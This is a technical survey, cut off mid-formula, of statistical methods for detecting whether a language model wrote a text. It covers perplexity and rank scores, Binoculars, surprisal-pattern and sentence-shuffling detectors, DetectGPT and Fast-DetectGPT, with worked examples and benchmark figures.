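# Likelihood-based detection of a language model's own outputs when the source model is unknown

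## What these tests measure and what they are asked to decide

Likelihood-based detection is a family of statistical methods for judging whether a language model wrote a text. Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. Running the model over a finished text therefore gives the probability it assigns to each word in that text, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text written by a model than for text written by a person. Researchers call these methods zero-shot detectors because they need only a scoring model and a threshold, with no watermark in the text and no training on labelled examples of human and machine writing. The score depends on the scoring model as well as the text, but someone checking a suspicious text often does not know which model produced it, or whether any did.

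### From token probabilities to perplexity

Models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the idea of prediction with an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, which is "so beautifully" something. Most readers would expect "blue" or "clear", and nobody would expect "refrigerator". A language model puts numbers on such expectations. For each token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, write the conversion as

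q(x) = exp(ℓ(x)/τ) / Σ exp(ℓ(v)/τ)

where ℓ(x) is the logit of token x and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The temperature τ is a setting that whoever runs the model can change; at τ = 1 the formula gives the model's plain probabilities.

These probabilities depend on everything earlier in the text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) gives an example in which the word after "The sun" is "is" with probability 0.40 and "also" with probability 0.20. The word "rises" then has probability 0.88 after "also", because of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*, but only 0.001 after "is". The probability of a longer stretch is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "also rises" gets 0.20 × 0.88 = 0.176.

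The product of several hundred token probabilities is too small to compute with directly, so the tests use logarithms. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens and flipping the sign gives the average negative log-probability, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity. A text with low perplexity is predictable under the scoring model.

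Suppose a toy model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to three tokens at every position, regardless of what came before. Logits of 0.693, 0 and 0 at temperature 1 would give these probabilities. Suppose also that a text is four tokens long.

| Tokens in the text | Probability of the text | Log-likelihood | Average negative log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token four times | 1/16 | −2.773 | 0.693 | 2 |
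| Top token twice, a lower token twice | 1/64 | −4.159 | 1.040 | 2.83 |
| A lower token four times | 1/256 | −5.545 | 1.386 | 4 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the text is as hard to predict as a series of picks from four equally likely options.

Entropy is the average negative log-probability expected before a token is picked. For the toy model it is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.040 nats per position, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Entropy depends only on the model's options, so all three texts in the table have the same entropy and differ only in perplexity. The middle row's average matches the entropy because half its tokens are the top token. A program that draws tokens at the stated probabilities also picks the top token half the time, so its average over a long text settles at 1.040. Radvand and colleagues prove the corresponding result for real models,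 in which each token depends on the ones before it. When the tokens come from another source, the average settles instead at the cross-entropy, which is the expected negative log-probability of that source's tokens under the scoring model. For a writer who used the three toy tokens equally often, it would be 1.155. Most likelihood-based tests rely on gaps like this one, which is about 0.115 nats per token and too small to detect reliably in four tokens.

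### Three questions that share a score

People use these tests to answer three different questions. In detection, the question is whether any model wrote the text. In attribution, it is whether a particular model or family of models wrote it. In membership inference, it is whether the text was in a particular model's training data, whoever wrote it.

For detection, the machine side of the comparison is the pooled output of every model that might have been used, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a mixture of many models' distributions. The boundary of the human side is unclear, because a person may draft a paragraph and have a model polish it, and whether the result counts as machine text depends on the definition. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) distinguishes users who want to catch any AI involvement from users who care only about a high share of AI tokens, and notes that this choice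 changes a text's label regardless of where the text came from.

A text that fails an attribution test may still be machine-generated. One of the tests that Radvand and colleagues propose, for example, distinguishes a named model A from every other source, including people and other models. Another of their tests takes two lists of models, such as those an employer has approved and those it has banned, and attributes a text to whichever list contains the model that gives the text the lowest perplexity. This test assumes that the author is on one of the lists, so it will attribute even a human-written page to one of them.

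Membership inference is the easiest of the three to confuse with another. The word "rises" gets probability 0.88 after "The sun also", but a person chose those words, and the probability is high because the title is well known. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, state detection and membership inference as separate hypothesis tests, one about where the text came from and one about what the training set contained, but they also prove that the same statistic is best for both under idealised conditions. A text can therefore have very low perplexity under a model because the model wrote it or because the model trained on it.

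### What the investigator knows about the source

Detection is easiest when the tester knows or suspects which model produced the text and can read that model's token probabilities. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, such as the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, so their probabilities are available. Some closed services also return them. Radvand and colleagues list OpenAI's Chat Completions interface and Cohere's chat interface as returning token log-probabilities, and Anthropic's Claude interface as not returning them.

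When the source is known but can only be queried, the investigator can estimate each token's probability by giving the model the preceding text, sampling the next token many times, and counting how often the actual token comes up. In experiments by Radvand and colleagues, 1,000 samples per position brought detection close to its performance with exact probabilities in most settings. At that rate, a 500-token text requires half a million samples. Even then, a token with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 will be missing from its 1,000 samples about nine times in ten, which makes its estimated probability zero and the logarithm undefined.

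In the least favourable situation, the tester has only the text and must score it with a substitute model, hoping that it resembles the source. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, justify this by arguing that models trained on vast amounts of human writing share characteristic features. How well the substitution works is an empirical question.

The term "black-box" is best avoided because it covers both of the harder situations. Radvand and colleagues use it for a known model that they can only sample, while Bao and colleagues use it for a source that they cannot access and must replace with a substitute. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) also use it in the second sense in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, where the detector has only the text.

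Even when the source model is known and its probabilities are available, the tester rarely has the prompt, which influenced the model's choice of tokens. If a user told the toy model to avoid its top token, it could produce a text that has a perplexity of 4 when scored without that instruction, the least machine-like value in the table.

"Reference model" also has two uses. In work on detection, it often means the model whose probabilities the test uses. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, use it that way when describing curvature detectors, as does *AEyeDE* (2026) when describing an older tool that scores tokens by probability and rank. In membership inference, a reference model is a second model used for comparison. For example, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the model under test with a pretrained model that has not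 had access to the tested model's training data, so that text that is easy for any model to predict is not mistaken for memorised text. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) uses up to 256 reference models at once.

From here on, "reference model" is used only in the yardstick sense. The scoring model, which some papers call the evaluator, is the one whose probabilities the test uses. The source model is the one that wrote the text, if a model did. A substitute model is a scoring model used in place of a source model that is unknown or whose probabilities are unavailable. Papers usually call it a "surrogate" or "proxy".

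### The ideal test and its missing half

If one knew everything, the best test would be easy to state. Let P_M(x) be the probability that the model produces text x, and P_H(x) the probability that a human writer does. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_H(x)

In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It establishes that when both hypotheses are fully specified, flagging a text whenever the likelihood ratio Λ(x) exceeds a cut-off catches at least as many true cases as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) was an early paper to frame detection as a hypothesis test between "authentic" text and model output. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the likelihood-ratio rule as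 the best possible detector and works out what it could achieve.

When the source model is known and its probabilities can be read, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is available, apart from the effect of the missing prompt. The denominator is never available, because nobody has a function that returns the probability that people would write a given paragraph. The closest substitute is a language model trained on human writing, which is the same kind of object as the suspected source model.

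If human writers in the toy model use the three tokens equally often, each four-token text has probability 1/81 under human authorship. The likelihood ratio for the text with four top tokens is then 81/16, or about 5, which favours the model. But writers of formulaic prose, such as contract clauses, might use the top token 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. They would produce the same text with probability 0.41, so the ratio would drop to about 0.15, which favours a person. The text's perplexity is 2 in both cases, and the model's own probabilities don't determine which group of writers is the right comparison.

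Using perplexity alone assumes that people are equally likely to write any text of a given length. Better methods divide the text's probability by a reference value. Koike and colleagues sort many of these methods into two groups. Some use an external reference, such as a second model's probability for the same text, and others use the average probability of slightly altered versions of the text. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It treats human writing as a family of distributions and limits the false alarm rate for the worst case in that family.

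If the source model is unknown, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is missing too. Zhou and colleagues state that neither distribution is known and instead train a classifier on examples from both.

### Counting the errors

A test flags a text when its score passes a threshold, and the choice of threshold determines the test's false positive rate and true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of texts without the property that the test wrongly flags. These are human texts in detection and texts from outside the training data in membership inference. The true positive rate is the share of texts with the property that the test correctly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

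At a false positive rate of 1%, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays will flag about 100 of them. Radvand and colleagues cite a New York court that annulled a misconduct finding involving a 100% score from a commercial detector, because the university had not considered the contrary evidence or given the student a meaningful hearing. Since false positives can harm people, many researchers first fix the false positive rate, usually at 1%, and then report the true positive rate at that threshold. The fixed rate applies to the human texts used to set the threshold, and the rate can differ for other writers or genres.

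The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. *Glimpse* (2024) interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Wang and colleagues used a small substitute model to score text from five recent models, and plain likelihood reached an average AUROC of 0.772. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector usually rates the human text as the more machine-like of the two, as did one trained classifier for which Perrone and Romano measured 0.210.

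AUROC can be high even when a test is useless in practice. It is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the region below 1%, where a careful user would have to set the threshold, has a weight of only 1% in that average. In an extreme case, a tenth of human texts score above every machine text and the rest score below every machine text. The AUROC is then 0.90, but a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts falls within that top tenth and catches no machine texts.

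A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few machine texts at a low false positive rate. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, report a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 on one task that caught less than 20% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Perrone and Romano tested Fast-DetectGPT, the detector of Bao and colleagues, on text that models had written directly and on human text that models had rewritten. AUROC was only somewhat lower on the rewritten text, at 0.874 against 0.990, but the share caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 91.2% to 30.8%. The same happens in membership inference. The method in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) has an average AUROC of 0.826 over six datasets, yet on one of them it finds only 19.8% of the training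 texts at a 1% false positive rate, which is still more than twice the best rival's share.

*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted AUROC in which the weight halves with every five-percentage-point increase in false positive rate, so low false positive rates count most. Unweighted AUROC is still useful for some comparisons. Koike and colleagues chose it to test whether methods rank in the same order on detection and membership inference, because a single threshold would have been less reliable for that purpose.

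## Perplexity and rank scores, and why they need correcting

### The plain averages

Researchers used predictability to detect machine-generated text long before chatbots. In *Detecting Fake Content with Relative Entropy Scoring*, Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon (2008) targeted web spam, including junk e-mails and blog comments full of random content, and link farms made of thousands of generated pages. Measuring the share of common function words caught keyword lists, and duplicate detection caught pages copied from other sites, but neither method caught generators that imitated real word order. Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon (2011) later reported that language-model scores caught most generated text but missed the output of high-order Markov models, which pick each word according to the several words before it. A score based on relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from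 another, did catch this output, especially after training on a large corpus.

By 2019 text generators were neural networks, and detectors could use the same kind of network for scoring. According to *STADEE* (2023), Solaiman and colleagues introduced the simplest such test that year, a threshold on a text's average log-probability. *GLTR* (2019), by Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, is a tool that colours each word by its rank among the scoring model's candidates, ordered from most to least probable. The top ten words are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. In one example, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 scored a passage from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. No tokens were purple and very few were red. *STADEE* attributes such gaps to sampling, because generators usually draw from the most probable tokens and so leave out rare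 ones that people use.

Four simple scores came out of this work:

- Average log-likelihood is the logarithm of the perplexity with its sign flipped. A high value points to a machine.
- Average rank is the mean of the tokens' ranks. A low value points to a machine.
- Average log-rank takes the logarithm of each rank before averaging. A low value again points to a machine.
- Entropy is the average spread of the scoring model's next-token predictions along the text, whichever tokens actually follow.

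Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *DetectLLM*, combined two of these into the likelihood-to-log-rank ratio, or LRR:

LRR = − Σ log p(xᵢ) / Σ log r(xᵢ)

p(xᵢ) is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it, and r(xᵢ) is its rank. A high ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The table shows the calculation for two invented four-token texts that differ only in their last token.

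| | Text with a common last token | Text with a rare last token |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.0005 |
| Token ranks | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 1, 400 |
| Average log-likelihood | −1.18 | −2.50 |
| Average rank | 1.75 | 101 |
| Average log-rank | 0.45 | 1.67 |
| LRR | 2.63 | 1.50 |

One unusual word multiplies the average rank by almost 60, which makes plain rank a jumpy statistic. The logarithm tames it. The ratio adds something else. Suppose the scoring model spreads its probability thinly and its top candidate has a probability of only 0.05. A writer who picks that candidate adds 3.0 to the ratio's numerator and nothing to its denominator, so LRR rises, whereas log-likelihood alone would count the same choice as surprising and therefore human. LRR thus rewards a text for staying near the top of the list even where the list is long and flat. (If every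 token has rank 1, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.)

Su and colleagues tested the scores under easy conditions. Seven models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters each continued the first 30 tokens of human texts, and the model that wrote each continuation also scored it. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the same scores on Chinese texts that six generators continued from 30-token human openings. The figures are AUROC values.

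| Score | News | Wikipedia | Stories | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.808 | 0.762 | 0.930 | 0.743 |
| Rank | 0.722 | 0.757 | 0.829 | – |
| Log-rank | 0.838 | 0.809 | 0.950 | 0.746 |
| Entropy (high means machine) | 0.570 | 0.593 | 0.393 | 0.317 |
| LRR | 0.860 | 0.892 | 0.963 | 0.712 |

LRR beats the two scores it combines on all three English sets but loses to both on the Chinese one. Researchers have not settled whether high or low entropy indicates machine text. The original hypothesis was that models are over-confident, so their text would have low entropy. DetectGPT, which introduced a curvature-based detector, then reported the opposite, and Su and colleagues followed it in treating high entropy as the sign of machine text. That convention gives 0.317 on the Chinese texts, where the opposite convention would have given 0.683. It also gives only 0.259 in the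 English experiments when the generators sample conservatively.

The averages in the table also hide how much worse log-likelihood did with stronger models. When the source model was also the scorer, log-likelihood reached an AUROC on the Wikipedia paragraphs of 0.907 with GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the seven models, 0.688 with the 20-billion-parameter NeoX, and 0.429, slightly worse than chance, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama. Wikipedia is standard training material, so the human paragraphs may well be as predictable to a stronger model as its own random samples.

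### Where a fixed threshold fails

Much of a text's perplexity comes from its subject and the request behind it rather than from who wrote it, so a perplexity threshold can misclassify text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unremarkable given the request, but "capybara" next to "black holes" is surprising without it. The Falcon model gave the text a perplexity score of 2.20, well above the average for both machine and human text, so a perplexity threshold would classify it as human. DetectGPT also got it wrong, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, put the chance of AI authorship at 49.71%. Human text can also be mistaken for machine text, since "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3," has very low perplexity no matter who writes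 it.

Mistaking predictable human writing for machine text is the more harmful error, because a person is wrongly blamed. Formulaic or well-known wording, like the contract clauses and the Hemingway title above, has low perplexity whoever writes it. Writers with a smaller English vocabulary also tend to choose more common words, which lowers perplexity. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors wrongly classified as machine-generated 48% to 76% of essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test. No single perplexity cut-off can fix this, because one low enough to avoid flagging those essays would also miss machine text on any slightly unusual subject.

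### A reported inversion

A March 2026 benchmark seems to raise a deeper problem, that the perplexity signal points the wrong way. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports a "polarity inversion" in modern models and calls the signal's direction counter-intuitive. The benchmark used two sets of paired English answers, one pairing human answers with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answers and the other pairing them with Mistral-7B answers. Each pair was matched to within 20% in length so that length would not reveal the source. Five small models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families scored the answers.

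Machine answers were much more predictable than human ones. With GPT-2 Small, the median perplexity on the ChatGPT set was 44.3 for human answers and 11.4 for machine answers. Across all five scorers and both sets, the machine median was between 0.24 and 0.45 of the human median. This confirms the usual pattern, which Solaiman and colleagues assumed for their threshold in 2019 and Hans and colleagues describe as well known. The name "inversion" is misleading, because the result is inverted only relative to a naive rule that treats high perplexity as the sign of a machine. That rule does worse than chance on this data, and reversing it gives AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.93.

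Baidya and colleagues attribute the low perplexity to training, which pushes models towards fluent, high-probability wording. Sampling must have helped too, at least on the Mistral set, where they generated answers at a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens. Many of the human answers came from a Reddit forum, where people write loosely. As a scoring model, GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, reached 0.910 on the ChatGPT set and 0.907 on the Mistral set, while GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, reached 0.892 and 0.931. An old and tiny substitute for the source model was therefore good enough for these answers. However, both generators date from 2023 or earlier, and the benchmark covers only English question-and-answer text, so the results may not hold for current models or other genres.

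### Binoculars: dividing by the expected surprise

Hans and colleagues deal with the missing prompt by asking how surprising the text is compared with how surprising a model's own choices would have been in the same places. Their detector, Binoculars, uses two models. In the terms used here, one is the scoring model S and the other a reference model R, and the score is

B(x) = [ −(1/L) Σᵢ log S(xᵢ) ] / [ −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ R(v) log S(v) ]

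L is the number of tokens, and every probability is conditional on the text up to position i. The numerator is the logarithm of the perplexity, the same average as before. The denominator is the cross-perplexity. At each position it runs over every token v in the vocabulary, takes the surprise that v would have caused under S, and weights it by the probability that R gives to v. It therefore measures the average surprise S would register if R were choosing each next token. A score below a global threshold of 0.901 counts as machine text. S is Falcon-7B-Instruct and R is Falcon-7B, the base model from which the instruction-following version comes. (The paper's equations and its description in words assign the two roles differently; this version follows the models that the experiments used.)

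The capybara text shows how the division works. Its numerator was high, at 2.20, but its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. The denominator is the expected surprise, and it was high because the next word is hard to guess in a passage about a capybara and black holes, so both models spread their probability over many candidates. The text's actual surprise was well below that. A dull paragraph with a numerator of 1.1 and a denominator of 1.5 would also score 0.73, at half the log-perplexity. The division cancels whatever makes a passage hard to predict in general, so the score measures whether the writer kept closer to the likely words than one would expect.

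The correction is only partial. Neither Falcon model assigns much probability to "capybara" at its first appearance, so that token adds its full surprisal to the numerator but barely changes the denominator. The correction helps in the sentences that follow. A few such tokens have little effect on the score of a long text, but they might noticeably raise the score of a two-sentence reply to a strange request.

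The two models need to be similar. Binoculars relies on a person's choices diverging from S more than R's choices do, which is expected if the two models resemble each other more than either resembles a person. In the Binoculars experiments, the method worked best with two models of nearly equal ability. Using two models doesn't guarantee a useful correction, though. Baidya and colleagues tried a cruder method, subtracting a small model's log-likelihood from a large model's, and got an AUROC of 0.501 on ChatGPT answers, which is chance, and 0.687 on Mistral answers. Unlike this subtraction, the Binoculars denominator uses the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens the writer did not choose.

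If a text is a plain random draw from R, its average surprise under S settles at the cross-perplexity, so its score settles at 1. Hans and colleagues report that human texts also average about 1, so Binoculars can separate machine text from human text only when the generator favors likely tokens more than a plain draw would. Chat models in ordinary use generally do, but the score fails under some sampling settings.

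In 2024, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT samples across news, creative writing and student essays, with no training on ChatGPT output and a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. The paper used that rate because it was the lowest that could be measured reliably within the computing budget. On a collection of instruction-following answers, Binoculars detected 92% of GPT-3 samples and 89.57% of GPT-4 samples, this time at the global threshold. Asking Llama-2 to write like Carl Sagan or to avoid sounding robotic made little difference to detection, and asking it to write like a pirate lowered the detection rate by one percentage point.

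The score still misclassifies some predictable human writing. Of 11 famous texts, three fell on the machine side of the threshold, and the US Constitution scored 0.76, close to the capybara passage. The paper argues that this is consistent with what the score measures, since a model could easily have produced a text it has memorised, and that flagging such text may be acceptable for some purposes, such as plagiarism detection. But people who quote or imitate well-known documents in their own writing could be wrongly flagged.

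The evidence for non-native writers is better but narrow. Binoculars correctly classified as human 99.67% of essays from a web forum where English learners seek feedback, and the figure was the same after grammar correction. That is about one false alarm in 300 essays, far below the commercial detectors' rates on TOEFL essays, though those rates come from a different set of essays. Correcting a learner's grammar doesn't turn the essay into one by a native speaker, so the before-and-after comparison shows only that grammatical errors made no difference.

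In languages that are rare in the Falcon models' training data, Binoculars makes the opposite error, flagging few human texts but missing much machine text. On Yang and colleagues' Chinese texts, it still reached an AUROC of 0.874, against 0.746 for the best plain average.

### The pattern of surprise

Perplexity and Binoculars both reduce a text to averages, which discard the order and spread of its tokens' surprisals, or negative log-probabilities. Suppose three six-token texts have surprisals of 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2; 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 6; and 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 6. Each averages 2, so all three have the same perplexity, about 7.4. The first is even, while the other two mix predictable tokens with surprising ones in different orders.

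Several detectors are based on the assumption that people write more like the uneven texts. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (2024) proposed a "burstiness" score for each text, the standard deviation of its tokens' ranks or probabilities divided by their mean. GPTZero had popularized the term with a coarser measure. Baidya and colleagues applied the same ratio to the perplexities of whole sentences and found it among the most useful of more than 60 features in a classifier. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.904 when trained on the Mistral answers and tested on the ChatGPT ones.

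DivEye, the detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025), takes the idea furthest. It computes each token's surprisal under GPT-2 and reduces the sequence to nine numbers. Four are the mean, variance, skewness (whether there is a tail of very surprising tokens) and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) of the surprisals. Two are the mean and variance of the change in surprisal from each token to the next. The last three are the variance, entropy and autocorrelation of the change in those changes. The autocorrelation shows whether abrupt shifts follow one another in a regular way.

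The second and third invented texts show what the later features add. Both have a variance of 9.6, but the variance of their token-to-token changes is 25.2 for the text that jumps back and forth and 7.2 for the one whose surprising tokens come at the end. The mean change, another of the nine features, carries almost no information. It is 1.2 in both texts because successive changes cancel, so it depends only on the first and last tokens and the length of the text. In a text of several hundred tokens it will be close to zero whoever wrote it.

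In a preliminary check on 200 human essays and 200 from GPT-4 Turbo, the machine essays had lower average surprisal and lower variance. Basani and Chen then trained an XGBoost classifier on the nine features using labelled human and machine texts. On RAID, a large benchmark that covers many generators, genres and sampling strategies, it reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.844 for Binoculars. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 93.6% of machine texts, and Binoculars caught 79.0%. The features describing second-order changes in surprisal had the most weight in the classifier, at 39.4%, and the four distribution features had 34.2%.

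MAGE, another benchmark with mixed genres and generators, was harder. DivEye reached an AUROC of 0.88 and Binoculars 0.71, but at the paper's operating point DivEye wrongly flagged 26.3% of human texts as machine-written. Replacing GPT-2 with the much larger Llama-3.1-8B raised DivEye's AUROC only to 0.91. Adding the Binoculars score as a tenth feature lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.87.

### Shuffling the sentences

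*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) tests the structure of a text by shuffling it. The hypothesis is that a model, because it writes one token at a time, ties each sentence closely to the ones before it, so shuffling should disrupt machine text more than human text. The program shuffles the sentences within each paragraph and keeps the paragraphs in order. If the text is a single sentence, it shuffles the words. GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, then computes the perplexity of the original and shuffled versions.

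The method derives five features from these two perplexities: their sum, difference, ratio, log-ratio and percentage change. For each genre, it first fits one probability curve to each feature's values in human texts and another to its values in machine texts. When a new text is classified, each feature counts as one vote for the curve that gives its value the higher density, and the majority wins. The votes are not independent, because the log-ratio and the percentage change are both simple transformations of the ratio. With well-fitted curves, those three features will almost always agree and decide the majority by themselves.

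The table below gives results on RAID, averaged over eight genres. The plain scores in the lower rows benefited from a fitted classifier that set their cut-offs.

| Method | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Luminol-AIDetect | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| LRR | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| Log-rank | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Log-likelihood | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Entropy | 18.2% | 17.0% |
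| Rank | 20.8% | 12.4% |

Luminol-AIDetect falsely flags human text less often than Binoculars but misses more machine text. Most of its misses are scientific abstracts, of which it fails to detect 15.3%. However, on news articles in 18 languages, it missed 8.7% on average, while Binoculars missed 82.3%, consistent with the weakness Hans and colleagues had found in their own tests. Luminol-AIDetect's miss rate varied widely by language and was 51.3% in Slovenian.

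DivEye and Luminol-AIDetect are both called "zero-shot" in their papers, but neither is zero-shot in the usual sense. DivEye trains a classifier on labelled texts, and Luminol-AIDetect needs labelled human and machine examples from each genre it is used on. An investigator with a suspicious document from a new genre would first have to collect such examples, and the machine-written ones would presumably come from a different model than the one that wrote the document.

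The two papers also report different results for Binoculars on the same benchmark. Basani and Chen report that it detects 79.0% of RAID's machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, while La Cava and Tagarelli report 98.3% at 0.5%. The difference most likely comes from the mix of texts, since the lower figure pools four sampling strategies.

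## Curvature scores

Like Luminol-AIDetect, curvature scores compare a text with altered versions of itself. The same scoring model computes the log-likelihood of the text and of close alternatives to it, and the text is classified as machine-written if its log-likelihood is clearly higher.

### DetectGPT: a text against its rewrites

In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that most small changes to a model's text make it less probable under that model, while small changes to human text may raise or lower its probability. They compare this pattern to an accidental watermark, since a model that imitates people imperfectly can be identified by the phrasings it favors.

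The procedure has four steps:

1. Blank out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are missing.
2. Have T5, a model trained to fill in missing text, refill the blanks. Repeat from the start until there are 100 rewrites.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of the original and of every rewrite under the scoring model.
4. Subtract the rewrites' average from the original's log-likelihood, then divide by the rewrites' standard deviation.

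Before the division, the quantity is

d(x) = log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)]

where p is the scoring model, x the text and x̃ a rewrite of it. (A membership inference test called the neighbourhood attack uses the same formula.) The division typically added about 0.02 to the AUROC.

Suppose a machine text has a log-likelihood of −200 and four rewrites of it have −206, −204, −209 and −205. The rewrites average −206, so d is 6, and dividing by their standard deviation of 2.16 gives a score of 2.8. Now suppose a human text has a log-likelihood of −260 and its rewrites have −258, −263, −261 and −256. Its d is −0.5 and its score is −0.16. The human text's low log-likelihood doesn't raise or lower its score by itself, because its rewrites are about equally improbable.

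### Why "curvature" is a loose name

The name comes from picturing log p as a landscape over all possible texts. At a peak the ground falls away in every direction, and calculus describes this with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the curvature in all directions and is negative at a peak. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to d in two moves. They first use a known result for estimating a trace with random vectors z whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

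tr(H) = E[zᵀHz]

They then replace the second derivative along z with a finite difference, f(x + z) + f(x − z) − 2f(x), where f is log p and the step size is 1. If z and −z are equally likely, the two outer terms have the same average, and the result is

f(x) − E[f(x + z)] ≈ −tr(H)/2

The left-hand side has the same form as d. In one dimension, f(x) = −x² has a second derivative of −2. At its peak, steps of +1 and −1 both lower f by 1, so both sides equal 1.

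The curvature argument is more an analogy than a derivation. Texts are discrete, so a function of them has no derivatives. Mitchell and colleagues instead imagine a space of meanings, which nobody constructs, where T5's rewrites count as small steps in random directions. But replacing 15% of the words is not a small step, and nothing makes T5's changes symmetric. Without symmetry, a plain slope can produce a nonzero score that looks like curvature. On the straight line f(x) = x, steps of +1 and −1 cancel and the formula correctly gives zero, but if every step is −1, it gives 1.

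Papers even disagree on the sign of the curvature. Mitchell and colleagues say that machine text lies in regions of negative curvature, the usual convention for a peak, while Bao and colleagues call the same property positive curvature. Both methods flag text with high scores as machine-generated. It's safer to read the score as a comparison between the text and alternatives to it, and to ask where those alternatives come from.

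### The 2023 results and what they cost

Mitchell and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to NeoX with 20 billion. Each model continued the first 30 tokens of human texts by plain sampling at temperature 1, then scored its own output. DetectGPT had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. It averaged 0.97 on news articles and 0.92 on Wikipedia paragraphs, while log-rank, the best earlier score, averaged 0.87 on both. On stories, it was only 0.01 above log-rank's 0.96. Its lowest result was 0.79, for NeoX on Wikipedia.

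For two models with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 and Jurassic-2 Jumbo, DetectGPT averaged 0.83. An OpenAI classifier trained on millions of GPT-2 samples averaged 0.82, and plain log-likelihood averaged 0.69.

These results depended on the refilling model as well as the scoring model. Larger versions of T5 gave better detection for source models of every size. Refilling the blanks with random words worked poorly, since a random word lowers the probability of almost any text, whether a person or a model wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues also suspected that weak rewrites caused the lower scores on biomedical answers, and they noted that T5 may lose track of the blanks when a long text has more than 20.

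DetectGPT also required a lot of computation. Its accuracy kept improving up to about 100 rewrites, and the scoring model had to read each one in full because changing one word changes the probability of every word after it.

DetectGPT's lead did not carry over to later models. In *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on text from 12 open-weight models, again with the source model as scorer. DetectGPT averaged 0.807, slightly below plain log-likelihood at 0.825, and reached only 0.638 on the 13-billion-parameter Llama.

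### Fast-DetectGPT: alternatives for each token

Fast-DetectGPT, a detector by Bao and colleagues, removes the rewriting step. It leaves the text unchanged and evaluates the other tokens that could have come next at each position. These alternatives never become part of the context for later positions, so one pass of the scoring model over the text gives predictions for all of them.

Let p be the scoring model and q a sampling model, which proposes the alternatives and may be the same model. The score is

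d(x) = [ log p(x) − μ ] / σ

μ = Σⱼ μⱼ, where μⱼ = Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

σ² = Σⱼ [ Σᵥ q(v) (log p(v))² − μⱼ² ]

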